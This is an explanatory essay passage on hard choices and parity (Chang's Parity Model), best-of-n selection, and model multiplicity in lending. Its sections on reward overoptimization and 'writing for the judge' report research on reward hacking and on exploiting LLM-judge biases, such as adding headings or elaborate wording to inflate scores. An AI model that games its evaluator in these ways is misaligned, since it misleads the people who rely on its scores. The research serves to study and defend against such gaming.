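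Ballegaard, Kajita and Nicholas (2021), in *Users' Experience in Digital Architectural Design*, kept people's statements available in this way. They wanted to choose among thousands of generated floor plans for homes that suit wheelchair users, and worried that architects who walk would misjudge what those users need. They interviewed accessibility professionals and a wheelchair user who represents disability organizations, and collected blog posts about living with impaired mobility. They learned from the interviews that many wheelchair users want to see much of their home at a glance, for safety and social reasons. One blogger described a supposedly accessible hotel room whose door was the wrong width.

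Their software measures each plan, and the architect decides which measurements are relevant to which statements. The Toronto survey turned preferences into numbers at the start. Ballegaard and colleagues also use numbers to search, but they keep the original statements, so another architect can read the blogger's words and argue that the chosen plan doesn't address them. However, blogs and interviews can't fully replace watching someone move around a home, and the researchers call for more user data.

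### Where fieldwork goes wrong

Fieldwork is slow, and its samples are usually small. Ballegaard and colleagues held two expert interviews, and "several volunteers" tested the measures for an office of 270 people. A few people can reveal that a measure leaves something out, as in Toronto, but they are too few to estimate how many of their colleagues it bothers.

Researchers also influence what they find. People may behave differently when someone is watching, and the questions they are asked influence their answers. The volunteers in the old office scored the six measures the team had already chosen, so the exercise could show that the distraction measure was wrong but was unlikely to reveal a missing seventh measure. Ballegaard and colleagues prepared drawings and images for their interviews to make sure everyone understood the topics. This probably helped, but it also drew attention to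 whatever the pictures showed.

The hardest problem to detect is research done to justify a decision already made. Autodesk designed and occupied the Toronto office and was developing software based on the method, so it had reason to want favorable results. An outside partner can help. The American Society of Interior Designers says it worked with Cornell University and others to study its own headquarters before and after the move. But an outsider who arrives after the decision may still hear mostly from people who defend it.

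Even careful fieldwork may leave two good layouts, one quieter and one with shorter walks, and it can't settle how much quiet a shorter walk is worth. Before the first visit, the team can write down which findings would make it switch from its favorite layout to the other. If nobody can think of any, the visit won't help them choose.

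## A proposal that machines hand hard choices to people

In *Hard Choices* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang defines a hard choice as one where each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Choosing between a quieter office layout and one with shorter walks would be an example. She thinks that more information often wouldn't show which option is better, and that AI systems should learn to recognize these cases and leave them to people.

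### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a student could become a lawyer or a philosopher. Law offers financial security, philosophy offers intellectual excitement, and neither career seems better for this student. It is tempting to conclude that the two are equally good. Chang tests this by improving one of them slightly:

1. Neither the legal career nor the philosophical one is better.
2. A legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
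3. The better-paid legal career is still not better than the philosophical one.
4. So the original careers were not equally good. If they had been, anything better than one would also have been better than the other.

The philosophical career is therefore neither better than the legal one, nor worse, nor equally good.

The same test works on the building plans from the first section. Plan A costs 90 units and plan B costs 80, but A gets an extra hour of daylight. If the client values that hour at exactly 10 units, the plans tie, and cutting A's cost to 89 makes A better. But suppose the client can only say that the hour is worth between 8 and 12 units. At 89, A costs 9 more than B, which is still within that range, so neither plan is clearly better. A is clearly better only when its cost falls below 88.

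Someone choosing between two candidates that pass every check can ask whether a trivial improvement to one would decide the choice. If it would, the two were about equally good and either will do. If it wouldn't, a coin toss may ignore a difference that matters.

### Incommensurable but still comparable

If two values are incommensurable, no common unit measures both, so we can't say, for instance, that the satisfaction of philosophy is 1.18 times the security of law. The idea goes back to Greek geometry. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, recount how the Pythagoreans discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things without a common measure can be comparable.

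Options are incomparable if nothing positive can be said about how they compare. In *Hard Choices*, Chang points out that a lifetime achievement clearly adds more to a life than a slice of apple pie, though no unit measures both. Incommensurability therefore doesn't make a choice hard by itself. (Philosophers use these words in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies "incommensurable" to any two options that are neither better, worse nor equally good, which would include the two careers.)

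Chang thinks the careers are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. Two options are on a par if they differ in value but neither is better. Such options tend to be very different in kind but close in overall value, like two student essays that both deserve a B, one original but poorly developed and the other solid but derivative.

Chang uses a chain of examples to show that such different things are comparable at all. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart and the last sculptor are comparable. Chang holds that one small step can't make comparable people incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

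Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. The objection is serious because small steps can add up even when no single step seems to matter. The small-improvement argument doesn't rely on such a chain, but it shows only that the options aren't equal, not that they are on a par.

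### Ignorance, vagueness or parity?

Philosophers have offered several other explanations of hard choices, and each suggests a different response to two candidates that both pass.

| Explanation | How the two candidates relate | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Look for more evidence if it is worth the cost |
| Vagueness | "Better overall" is too imprecise to say which is better | Make the standard more precise, even arbitrarily |
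| Incomparability | No comparison holds between them | Take one without claiming that reasons favored it |
| Parity | They are comparable and differ in value, but neither is ahead | Commit to something that one of them offers, or drift into one |

Chang notes in *The Possibility of Parity* that defenders of the other three explanations all assume things can compare only as "better", "worse" or "equally good".

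Her main argument against ignorance concerns taste. Someone who has just tried a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie can judge that neither tastes better, and that adding cream to the pie doesn't change this. They don't seem to be missing any fact about their own enjoyment. The argument is persuasive for desserts, but much less so for software or buildings, where people are often ignorant of something important. The client choosing between plans A and B may never have worked in a dim room. It therefore makes sense to rule out ignorance first, with a further test or a site visit.

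Vagueness is harder to dismiss. A person can be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. "Better overall" may have borderline cases too. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that Chang's test can't distinguish these cases from incomparability, because in both, slightly improving one option leaves open which is better.

John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability in the encyclopedia's sense. Suppose plan A gradually gets cheaper. At first neither A nor B is better, and by the end A is. Somewhere in between there should be a stretch where it is false that B is better but indeterminate whether A is. Under Broome's "collapsing principle", roughly, A is already better in such a case. That removes the vague stretch, so there must be a perfectly sharp point where A becomes better, which is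 hard to believe. But the argument depends on the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also casts doubt on Broome's argument and shows that a formal model can contain both vagueness and incommensurability.

Chang replies that if the problem were only vagueness, any arbitrary way of making the words precise would do, but choosing a career that way seems wrong. This shows that people take the choice seriously. Vagueness could still be the cause, though, since people may also want a responsible person to decide how to make an important standard precise.

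Other critics deny that comparisons ever fail. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that if two things both have some degree of a quality, one must have at least as much of it as the other. They base this on how comparative words work in ordinary language. Risberg and Carlsson's *In defense of value incomparability* (2024) answers one set of their arguments, which assumes that anything good is better than anything that isn't. If Dorr and colleagues are right, parity doesn't exist, and hard choices are hard only because of ignorance or vagueness. A client would still find some choices hard, but Chang's objection to settling them arbitrarily would be much weaker.

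### What parity does to rankings

Parity isn't transitive the way "better than" is. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. But pie with cream is on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with plain pie, even though pie with cream is better than plain pie.

This can cause software that compares candidates two at a time to choose badly. Suppose the client considers plan B on a par with both plan A, which costs 90 units, and A+, the same plan at 89. In a knockout, the software first compares A+ with B, finds no winner, and happens to keep B when it picks at random. It then compares B with A, again finds no winner, and happens to keep A. The client ends up with A even though A+ was available for less. Comparing every candidate with every other and dropping any that loses a comparison prevents this.

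A single score can't represent these relations either. If candidates on a par get the same score, A and A+ must both have the same score as B, and so the same score as each other, even though A+ is better than A. A fixed weighted sum avoids this contradiction only by scoring one of A and B higher or making them exactly equal. Using ranges of weights, as discussed under grading rubrics, can leave the order of A and B undecided.

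Parity also complicates the test for dominance. Suppose a judge finds the first of two answers better on one criterion and neither better on the other four. The first answer dominates if the two are equal on those four, but if they are on a par, *Hard Choices* shows that the first needn't be better overall. A rubric that records both equality and parity as zero loses this distinction.

### Picking, committing and drifting

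Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in 1977. Chang accepts that picking is rational when options are equally good, as with two identical cans of soup, but she thinks a person can do more than pick when options are on a par.

Some reasons come from facts about the options, such as a lawyer's salary. If these reasons leave two careers on a par, Chang believes that the student can create a further reason by committing to something that one of them offers. A student who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy makes it count for more in their own life, and philosophy may then really be the better career for them. Another student could commit to financial security and have more reason to become a lawyer, and neither student would have made a mistake.

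People can also drift, taking an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest or will please their parents. Chang says many law students are drifters, but she considers drifting rational too.

It is hard to see why drifting should be acceptable if a coin toss isn't. Committing also looks much like picking at the moment of decision, since by Chang's account the existing reasons don't favor either side. The clearest difference comes later, when a team that committed to simple code over fast code has a reason to decide the next close case the same way. A coin toss would have given it no such reason and taught it nothing about what it wants.

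In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that the fact that options are on a par never by itself permits tossing a coin between them, but distinguishes this from outside considerations such as saving time. Saving time seems reason enough to toss a coin between two patches for a minor bug.

### The Parity Model

Chang's Parity Model is a proposal for AI systems that flag hard choices and ask people what matters most to them (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*). The fullest account, a workshop draft in *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang, 2025), has three main ideas.

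Chang proposes that the system take judgments about values as its inputs, such as the judgment that a candidate is productive or creative. As an example of what goes wrong otherwise, Chang cites a recruitment program at Amazon that treated similarity to past hires as a sign of quality. Most past hires were men, so the program marked down résumés that mentioned women's clubs.

The complaint about stand-ins has some support. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The remedy is less convincing, because someone has to judge that a candidate is productive, and labeling a biased manager's opinion a value doesn't make it more accurate.

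Designers should also build separate, smaller systems for different kinds of choice. The qualities of a good philosophy professor differ from those of a good factory manager, so one hiring model shouldn't cover both. Tasks can share a system if the same values matter for each.

The third idea is to bring people in when the leading options are on a par. In Chang's hiring example, the system finds two top candidates. Arun is more productive, and Bing is a more creative colleague. It sends both files to the hiring committee, and one of two things may happen:

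- The committee commits to productivity on the firm's behalf. The system then gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, keeps the rankings it has already delivered, and uses the new weight for later applicants.
- The committee drifts toward Arun. The system records that Arun got the job but continues to treat such pairs as hard.

Chang insists that the system can't replace the committee by predicting its answer, however accurately. Suppose the system wrongly assumed that the committee was committed to productivity. If Charlie later turned out to be slightly more productive than Delicia, the system would rank Charlie first without asking anyone, even though the committee would have found that choice hard too.

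The update may be impossible, because there may be no new weight that puts Arun ahead and keeps every earlier ranking in place. Pan and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a few raters whose past choices fitted no fixed weights. The order of cases also matters, because an applicant who arrives after the committee has committed to productivity faces a different standard from one who arrived the week before. Chang welcomes this as a sign that values develop, but a rejected applicant might reasonably call it unfair.

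### How far the project has got

The UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists the Parity Model among 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, that won seed grants of up to £200,000. Each project was to run for 12 months. Chang leads the Parity Model project with Nick Hawes, a professor of AI and robotics. Hawes spoke of "taking the first steps" in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*.

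Oxford's Faculty of Law says the team is working with simplified "toy" models, focusing particularly on recruitment. The team is also prototyping an app that uses a language model to help people with personal decisions. The app works out whether a choice is hard, goes through the values at stake, and asks the user what they could commit to.

The logician Kit Fine is supplying the mathematics. According to Chang's draft, it would represent the approximate difference between two options instead of giving each option a value. This could avoid the problem with single scores, but Chang acknowledges that such a system is very difficult to build.

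The April 2025 draft already mentions the grant, so the grant year should be over, but the team doesn't seem to have published any test of a working system. In Cherwell's February 2026 interview, *Ruth Chang*, Chang still described the fix as something AI developers need to make, and said it will be expensive. So there is no evidence yet that the method improves anyone's decisions.

### Can a machine tell that a choice is hard?

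Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify hard choices. An agent with several objectives usually combines them into one score, which always produces a winner or a tie. It can instead list the undominated options, but this doesn't identify hard choices either. In a choice between preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, both options are undominated because only the second includes cake, yet nobody would find the choice hard.

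An agent's uncertainty is no better as a signal. If the agent gives two options a 50% chance each, the options may be equally good, or the agent may lack information.

Wang also faults Chang for not saying which kind of AI she means and for ignoring chatbots, which can already describe a choice as hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because a chatbot predicts text and has no stake in the options. But the Parity Model only needs a system to flag the cases its users would find hard, whether or not the system finds them hard itself.

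The evidence on flagging is mixed. The experiments on grading rubrics showed that a model may reliably report conflicts when given an explicit rule to do so, but often name a winner when it has no such rule. They tested only whether the model detected conflicts, and many conflicts have a clear winner overall, so a system that flagged every conflict would flag too many.

Wang suggests using several scoring models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option first, the agent chooses it. If they disagree, the agent reports a hard choice. For the building plans, three models could value the extra hour of daylight at 8, 10 and 12 units. With A at 90 units, the model using 8 ranks B higher and the model using 12 ranks A higher, so the agent flags the pair. It also flags the pair with A at 89, but at 87 all three models rank A higher.

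This passes the small-improvement test, though Wang has not tried it. The result depends on which weights the designers consider reasonable. If they replaced 8 and 12 with 5 and 15, the agent would still flag the pair with A at 87. Designers could choose the weights by asking users about small improvements, and nobody would need to understand the word "parity". But the users' answers wouldn't show whether a choice was hard because of parity, vagueness or missing information.

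### Who may settle it?

Wang thinks that even an agent that recognized a hard choice could not resolve it, which would mean coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider what they want. An agent can select at random, but no known system can revise its own goals as freely as a person can. Wang also doubts that people should want a system that could, because its new goals might be dangerous and hard to trace, and because some trade-offs may be for people to make.

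Chang reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. She thinks only people can make the commitments that settle a hard choice. Her interviewer at Cherwell asked whether AI would then go wrong only in the hard cases. Chang compared AI to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career and spouse. None of their choices has to be bad, but the child ends up living the life the parents wanted.

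The comparison works well for careers and marriages but is weak for two equally sound database queries, where hardly anyone's identity is at stake. Wang allows people to pick arbitrarily in minor hard choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, and that also seems right for many candidates that pass every check.

The comparison also raises a problem for the hiring example. A student who commits to philosophy lives with the result, but when the committee commits to productivity, Bing loses the job. Chang's theory explains how people can give themselves reasons, but not why Bing should accept the committee's. The writer Stephen Downes makes a broader version of this objection, asking which human values AI is supposed to follow when there is no clear answer. Downes adds, correctly, that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, but they can still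 produce a ranking that doesn't show how close the choice was.

### How much can people review?

Flagging hard choices is useful only if someone has time to make them. When criteria conflict, hundreds of candidates in a batch of 1,000 can remain undominated. A system that sent them all to a reviewer would leave most of the choosing undone, and the reviewer would probably go through the list without considering each candidate carefully.

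Chang accepts in the draft that her model may be too slow for some uses, and suggests that AI is less suitable for fields full of hard cases. This is a reasonable answer for hiring or foster care, but it doesn't help with a self-driving car, which has to act within half a second. Wang points out that handing each hard choice to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and create new dangers.

People can instead make the hard choice earlier, when they set the rule. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of policies using past US data, removed the dominated ones, and showed the trade-off between deaths and regional inequality among the rest. They left policymakers to choose among the remaining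 policies. Once adopted, a policy ranks patients automatically, so nobody has to debate the trade-off each time a liver becomes available.

Commitments in the Parity Model could save time in a similar way, since each one settles some later cases. But an allocation rule still has to put one patient first when a liver arrives, even if a doctor would consider two patients on a par. Policymakers can defend the rule in public, but they can't tell the second patient that the first had a stronger claim.

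## Taking the highest-scoring answer from many samples

Best-of-n selection is a common way to avoid reading every answer a system generates. The system draws n answers to one question, scores each, and returns the one with the highest score. The score may come from an LLM judge or from a reward model, which is trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In both cases, the score is a measurable proxy for the quality people want. If it is a poor proxy, drawing more answers can lead to a worse choice.

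### Why the winner's score is too high

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. That option usually comes first both because it is good and because its estimate happened to be too high.

Suppose three options are equally good and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high on average. The error matters less when the options differ more. In a correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that the overestimate falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 unit apart and to 0.07 when they are 3 units apart. The chance of picking the best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 98%.

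The effect is larger with more candidates. Suppose the true values of 100 answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Its expected true value is

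score × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true values and *E* is the variance of the errors. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner is worth about 1.77.

Now suppose earlier checks have removed the weak answers. The remaining 100 are much more alike, and their true values have a variance of only 0.1 around the new average. The errors are as large as before.

| | *V* = 1 | *V* = 0.1 |
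|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 3.55 | 2.63 |
| Winner's true value | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| True value of the best answer | 2.51 | 0.79 |
| Share of the possible gain | 71% | 30% |

In the right-hand column, about 91% of the winner's score is error. The checks were still worth running because they raised the average quality. But the more alike the passing candidates are, the more the winner depends on error.

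### How much a judge recovers

In this model, the share of the possible gain that taking the highest-scoring answer captures equals the correlation between score and true value among the candidates. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured both on real answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A stored reference score stood in for true quality.

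The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from some prompts getting better answers than others, which doesn't help in choosing between four answers to one prompt. Taking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the gain that a perfect choice would have made over a random one.

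Landesberg then added a deliberately bad answer to each set. The overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain rose to 67%, although the judge was no better at separating the original four. A test of a judge should therefore use candidates as similar to each other as the ones it will choose between.

Five judges also scored a smaller sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of the possible gain |
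|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.23 | 19% |

The two columns are close, as the simple model predicts. But the reference scores are also a proxy, so the table doesn't show how well these judges would serve a particular reader.

Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs were tied. On a separate set of pairs, asking it to compare two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. But when judges had to compare every pair among four answers and Landesberg counted the tokens they used, direct comparison did worse than separate scores. Direct comparison can also introduce the order effects described under grading rubrics.

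### Correcting the estimate and improving the choice

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which pull each one toward the value expected beforehand. In the worked example, this means multiplying each score by *V* / (*V* + *E*). Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a version of this correction reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta.

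The correction can change which answer wins only when some scores are noisier than others, because equally noisy scores all shrink by the same factor. If *V* = 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 shrinks to 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1 and wins.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final version's score on it was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the score was 1 to 5 points higher.

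In an analysis of such rounds with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage was 5 points too high on average, and shrinking brought it within 0.6 points of the true figure. But none of the stricter rules that Hu and Tang tried for accepting a new version reliably improved the final result. Testing the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Fresh questions can therefore show roughly how good the winner is with little extra testing, but they can't improve the choice because they are used after it is made.

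More accurate scores raise the winner's expected worth. In the example with *V* = 0.1, averaging ten scores per answer reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.1 and increases the winner's expected worth from 0.24 to 0.56. This takes ten times as much scoring and works only if the errors are independent. Ten scores from one judge probably share most of that judge's biases.

### When more samples make things worse

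When errors are normal and independent, drawing more answers always helps. In the *V* = 1 example, going from 100 to 1,000 answers raises the winner's score from 3.55 to 4.58 and its worth from 1.77 to 2.29. In many experiments, however, quality rises and then falls while the score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which increasing the proxy reduces the true reward.

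Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with the small models and measured the result with the large one. For best-of-n, the gain in true reward followed this curve:

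gain = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √[ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*]

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from what the model usually writes. The coefficient *α* sets the early gains, and *β* sets how quickly the losses grow. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 with 10 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Most of the gain comes early, and drawing somewhat too many answers reduces it only slightly.

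Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*. The study can't show what happens when the labels differ from what people want, because it treated the large model's scores as the truth.

Gao and colleagues think quality falls mainly because a large search turns up answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

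### Heavy-tailed errors

A heavy-tailed distribution produces extreme values much more often than a normal one. Suppose the true values still have a variance of 1, but one score in 100 is more than 10 units too high, one in 1,000 is more than 100 too high, and so on. About 90% of batches of ten contain no error above 10, so selection usually works. In a batch of 1,000, the largest error usually exceeds 100, while the true values differ by only a few units. The answer with the largest error almost always has the highest score, and on average it is no better than a random one, so selecting from 1,000 samples helps less than selecting from ten.

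*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for training, where developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior. If the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty and still be no more useful than the original. The reward models tested in the paper looked light-tailed, so heavy-tailed errors may not be the main cause of current failures.

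Independent errors can't explain the worst failures because, however heavy their tail, they can at worst make the highest-scoring answer an average one. Selection did worse than that in an experiment in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). Huang, Block and colleagues used the model Phi-3-Mini to generate 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then chose among them with a small reward model. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than with a single answer, so the highest scores must have gone disproportionately to wrong answers. With the largest of their four reward models, the same procedure raised accuracy by 13.1%.

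### Fewer samples or a softer choice

The defense that takes the least compute is to draw fewer answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that as n grows, the expected true reward of best-of-n changes direction at most once. If it rises and then falls, a developer can find the peak with a simple search, but this requires true scores, or scores from a much better judge, for a sample of answers.

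Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to keep the simple best-of-n method. They judge it by win rate, which is how often the selected answer beats an ordinary one. If the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly, best-of-n with the right number of samples does as well as any method can, though it still fails with too many.

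Another option is soft best-of-n, which picks an answer at random, with each answer's chance proportional to e^(*λ* × score). With *λ* = 1, answers scoring 3, 2 and 1 have chances of 67%, 24% and 9%. A *λ* of zero makes every answer equally likely, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n.

To test this, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the reward model misleading only at the top, so that among the highest-scoring 5%, a higher score meant a worse answer. A batch of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one answer from that 5%, and a batch of 50 has a 92% chance. With batches of about 50 or more, soft selection with the best *λ* achieved 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer. In their experiments with trained reward models, a well-chosen n or *λ* also avoided the decline in true reward. Setting *λ* requires the same true scores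 as setting n. If the score is misleading throughout, the best setting is the one that chooses an answer at random.

### Distrusting unusual answers

A pessimistic selector lowers the scores of answers whose scores may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues' method selects an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so one extreme score can't dominate. With the small reward model that had lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6%, this method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, it raised accuracy by 12.4%, slightly less than ordinary best-of-n did. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. Sriraman and Block prove that this method can do badly on win rate, and propose a simpler one whose win rate doesn't fall as n grows.

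Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize individual answers that are unlike ordinary ones. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal computations, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The error is large when an answer is unlike those the network has seen. They trained the network only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and tested the method on answers from Llama 3.2 3B. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers.

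| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best n | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model, n = 512 | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, n = 512 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, n = 512 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two harder ones the system did better when it returned the most familiar-looking answer without using the reward model. This suggests testing whether a score adds anything before combining it with other signals.

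In one example, a long answer worked through a laundry problem step by step but halved the wrong person's laundry. The reward model ranked it among the best of 1,000 answers, and with the penalty it fell to 996th. The answer also didn't state its final result in the required format. Yu and colleagues say the penalty favors answers in the right format, so some of the improvement may come from formatting. Penalizing unfamiliar answers could also reject a correct but original one, and a school mathematics test is unlikely to reveal this problem.

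The extra computation is about as much as scoring the answer takes. Another option is to combine several reward models, but Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Yu and colleagues, found that this reduces the problem without eliminating it.

### Writing for the judge

So far the answers have come from a model that doesn't adapt to the selector. An author who knows what the judge tends to reward can cause its errors deliberately. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case where a judge gave work 4 out of 5 and a person gave it 2. The paper points out that an optimizer can exploit consistent leniency but not noise.

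In the worked example, suppose the true quality of the 100 answers has a variance of 0.1, and one author knows that adding headings raises the score by 1. This trick raises that answer's chance of winning from 1% to about 7.6%. To gain as much honestly, an author would have to improve the answer's true quality by more than three standard deviations.

Tricks like this work on some real judges. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. It always preferred more elaborate answers to plainer ones, and formatted answers to unformatted ones. Obvious filler didn't work, so the extra words have to sound substantial. Xu and colleagues also list a preference for a model's own output among the known biases of LLM judges, so a model that both writes and judges may favor its own answers over equally good ones from elsewhere.

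Training a model against the selector has a similar effect without anyone planning it. Reinforcement learning changes the model so that it produces high-scoring answers more often, whereas best-of-n only chooses among answers the model already writes. Gao and colleagues found that true reward also rose and then fell under this training, and in related experiments they saw models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Their study didn't cover deliberate manipulation by models, because they considered the models of 2022 too weak for it, and they warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

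Correcting for length may not be enough to prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied models trained directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Removing such a bias from a judge's verdicts also faces a mathematical obstacle. If a judge consistently rates elaborate answers 2 points higher, the answers may be 2 points better, or the judge may be biased toward elaboration. Xu and colleagues show that no number of comparisons can distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same verdicts. Correcting the scores therefore relies on the assumption that elaboration and quality are unrelated.

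Where that assumption holds, the correction can help a lot. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, with exactly five fully correct answers in each set, and added elaboration independently of quality. Without the correction, Llama 3.1 8B put half of the correct answers in its top five, and the correction raised the share to 82%. It made no difference for the strongest of the fifteen judges, which didn't have the bias. It lowered that share from 86% to 79% for a simulated unbiased judge, and also worsened results on two existing datasets where longer answers tended to be better.

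Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to check whether a correction is justified. An evaluator can collect trusted labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more labels, this test never led to an unjustified correction in 6,000 trials, though the data can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. The evaluator can also have the judge compare a plain and an elaborate version of the same content, which measures the bias directly. This requires extra writing and checking that both versions say the same thing. Both methods test only for a bias that someone has thought of, so an author who discovers a different habit of the judge can exploit it until the evaluator notices.

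## Lending and hiring models with equal accuracy

A lender can train thousands of models on the same past loans to predict who will repay. Its developers can vary the type of model, the applicant information it uses, or just the random numbers that training starts from. If the formal check is an accuracy target, such as correct predictions for 90% of past applicants, many of these models may pass. Some applicants will then get a loan under one passing model but not another. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Applicants bear the consequences of the lender's choice among these models, usually without knowing that there was a choice.

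### How far equally accurate models can disagree

Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 applicants. Every prediction is a yes or a no, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If they share *k* mistakes, they disagree on 200 − 2*k* applicants. That number ranges from 0, when they make the same 100 mistakes, to 200, when they share none and each model correctly predicts 100 of those 200.

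When there are more models to choose from, the choice can affect more people. If ten models are each wrong about a different 100 of the 1,000 applicants, any two disagree about only 200 people. But every applicant's result depends on which of the ten the lender uses, because each applicant is judged wrongly by one model and correctly by the other nine.

Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced a measure for each of these effects. Both measures compare the chosen model with its competitors, which are models whose error rates exceed its own by no more than a set tolerance. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to a single competitor. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor gives a different prediction. In the ten-model example, discrepancy is 20% and ambiguity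 is 100%. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the chosen model's error rate, plus the tolerance. This is the arithmetic above, extended to allow for slightly less accurate competitors.

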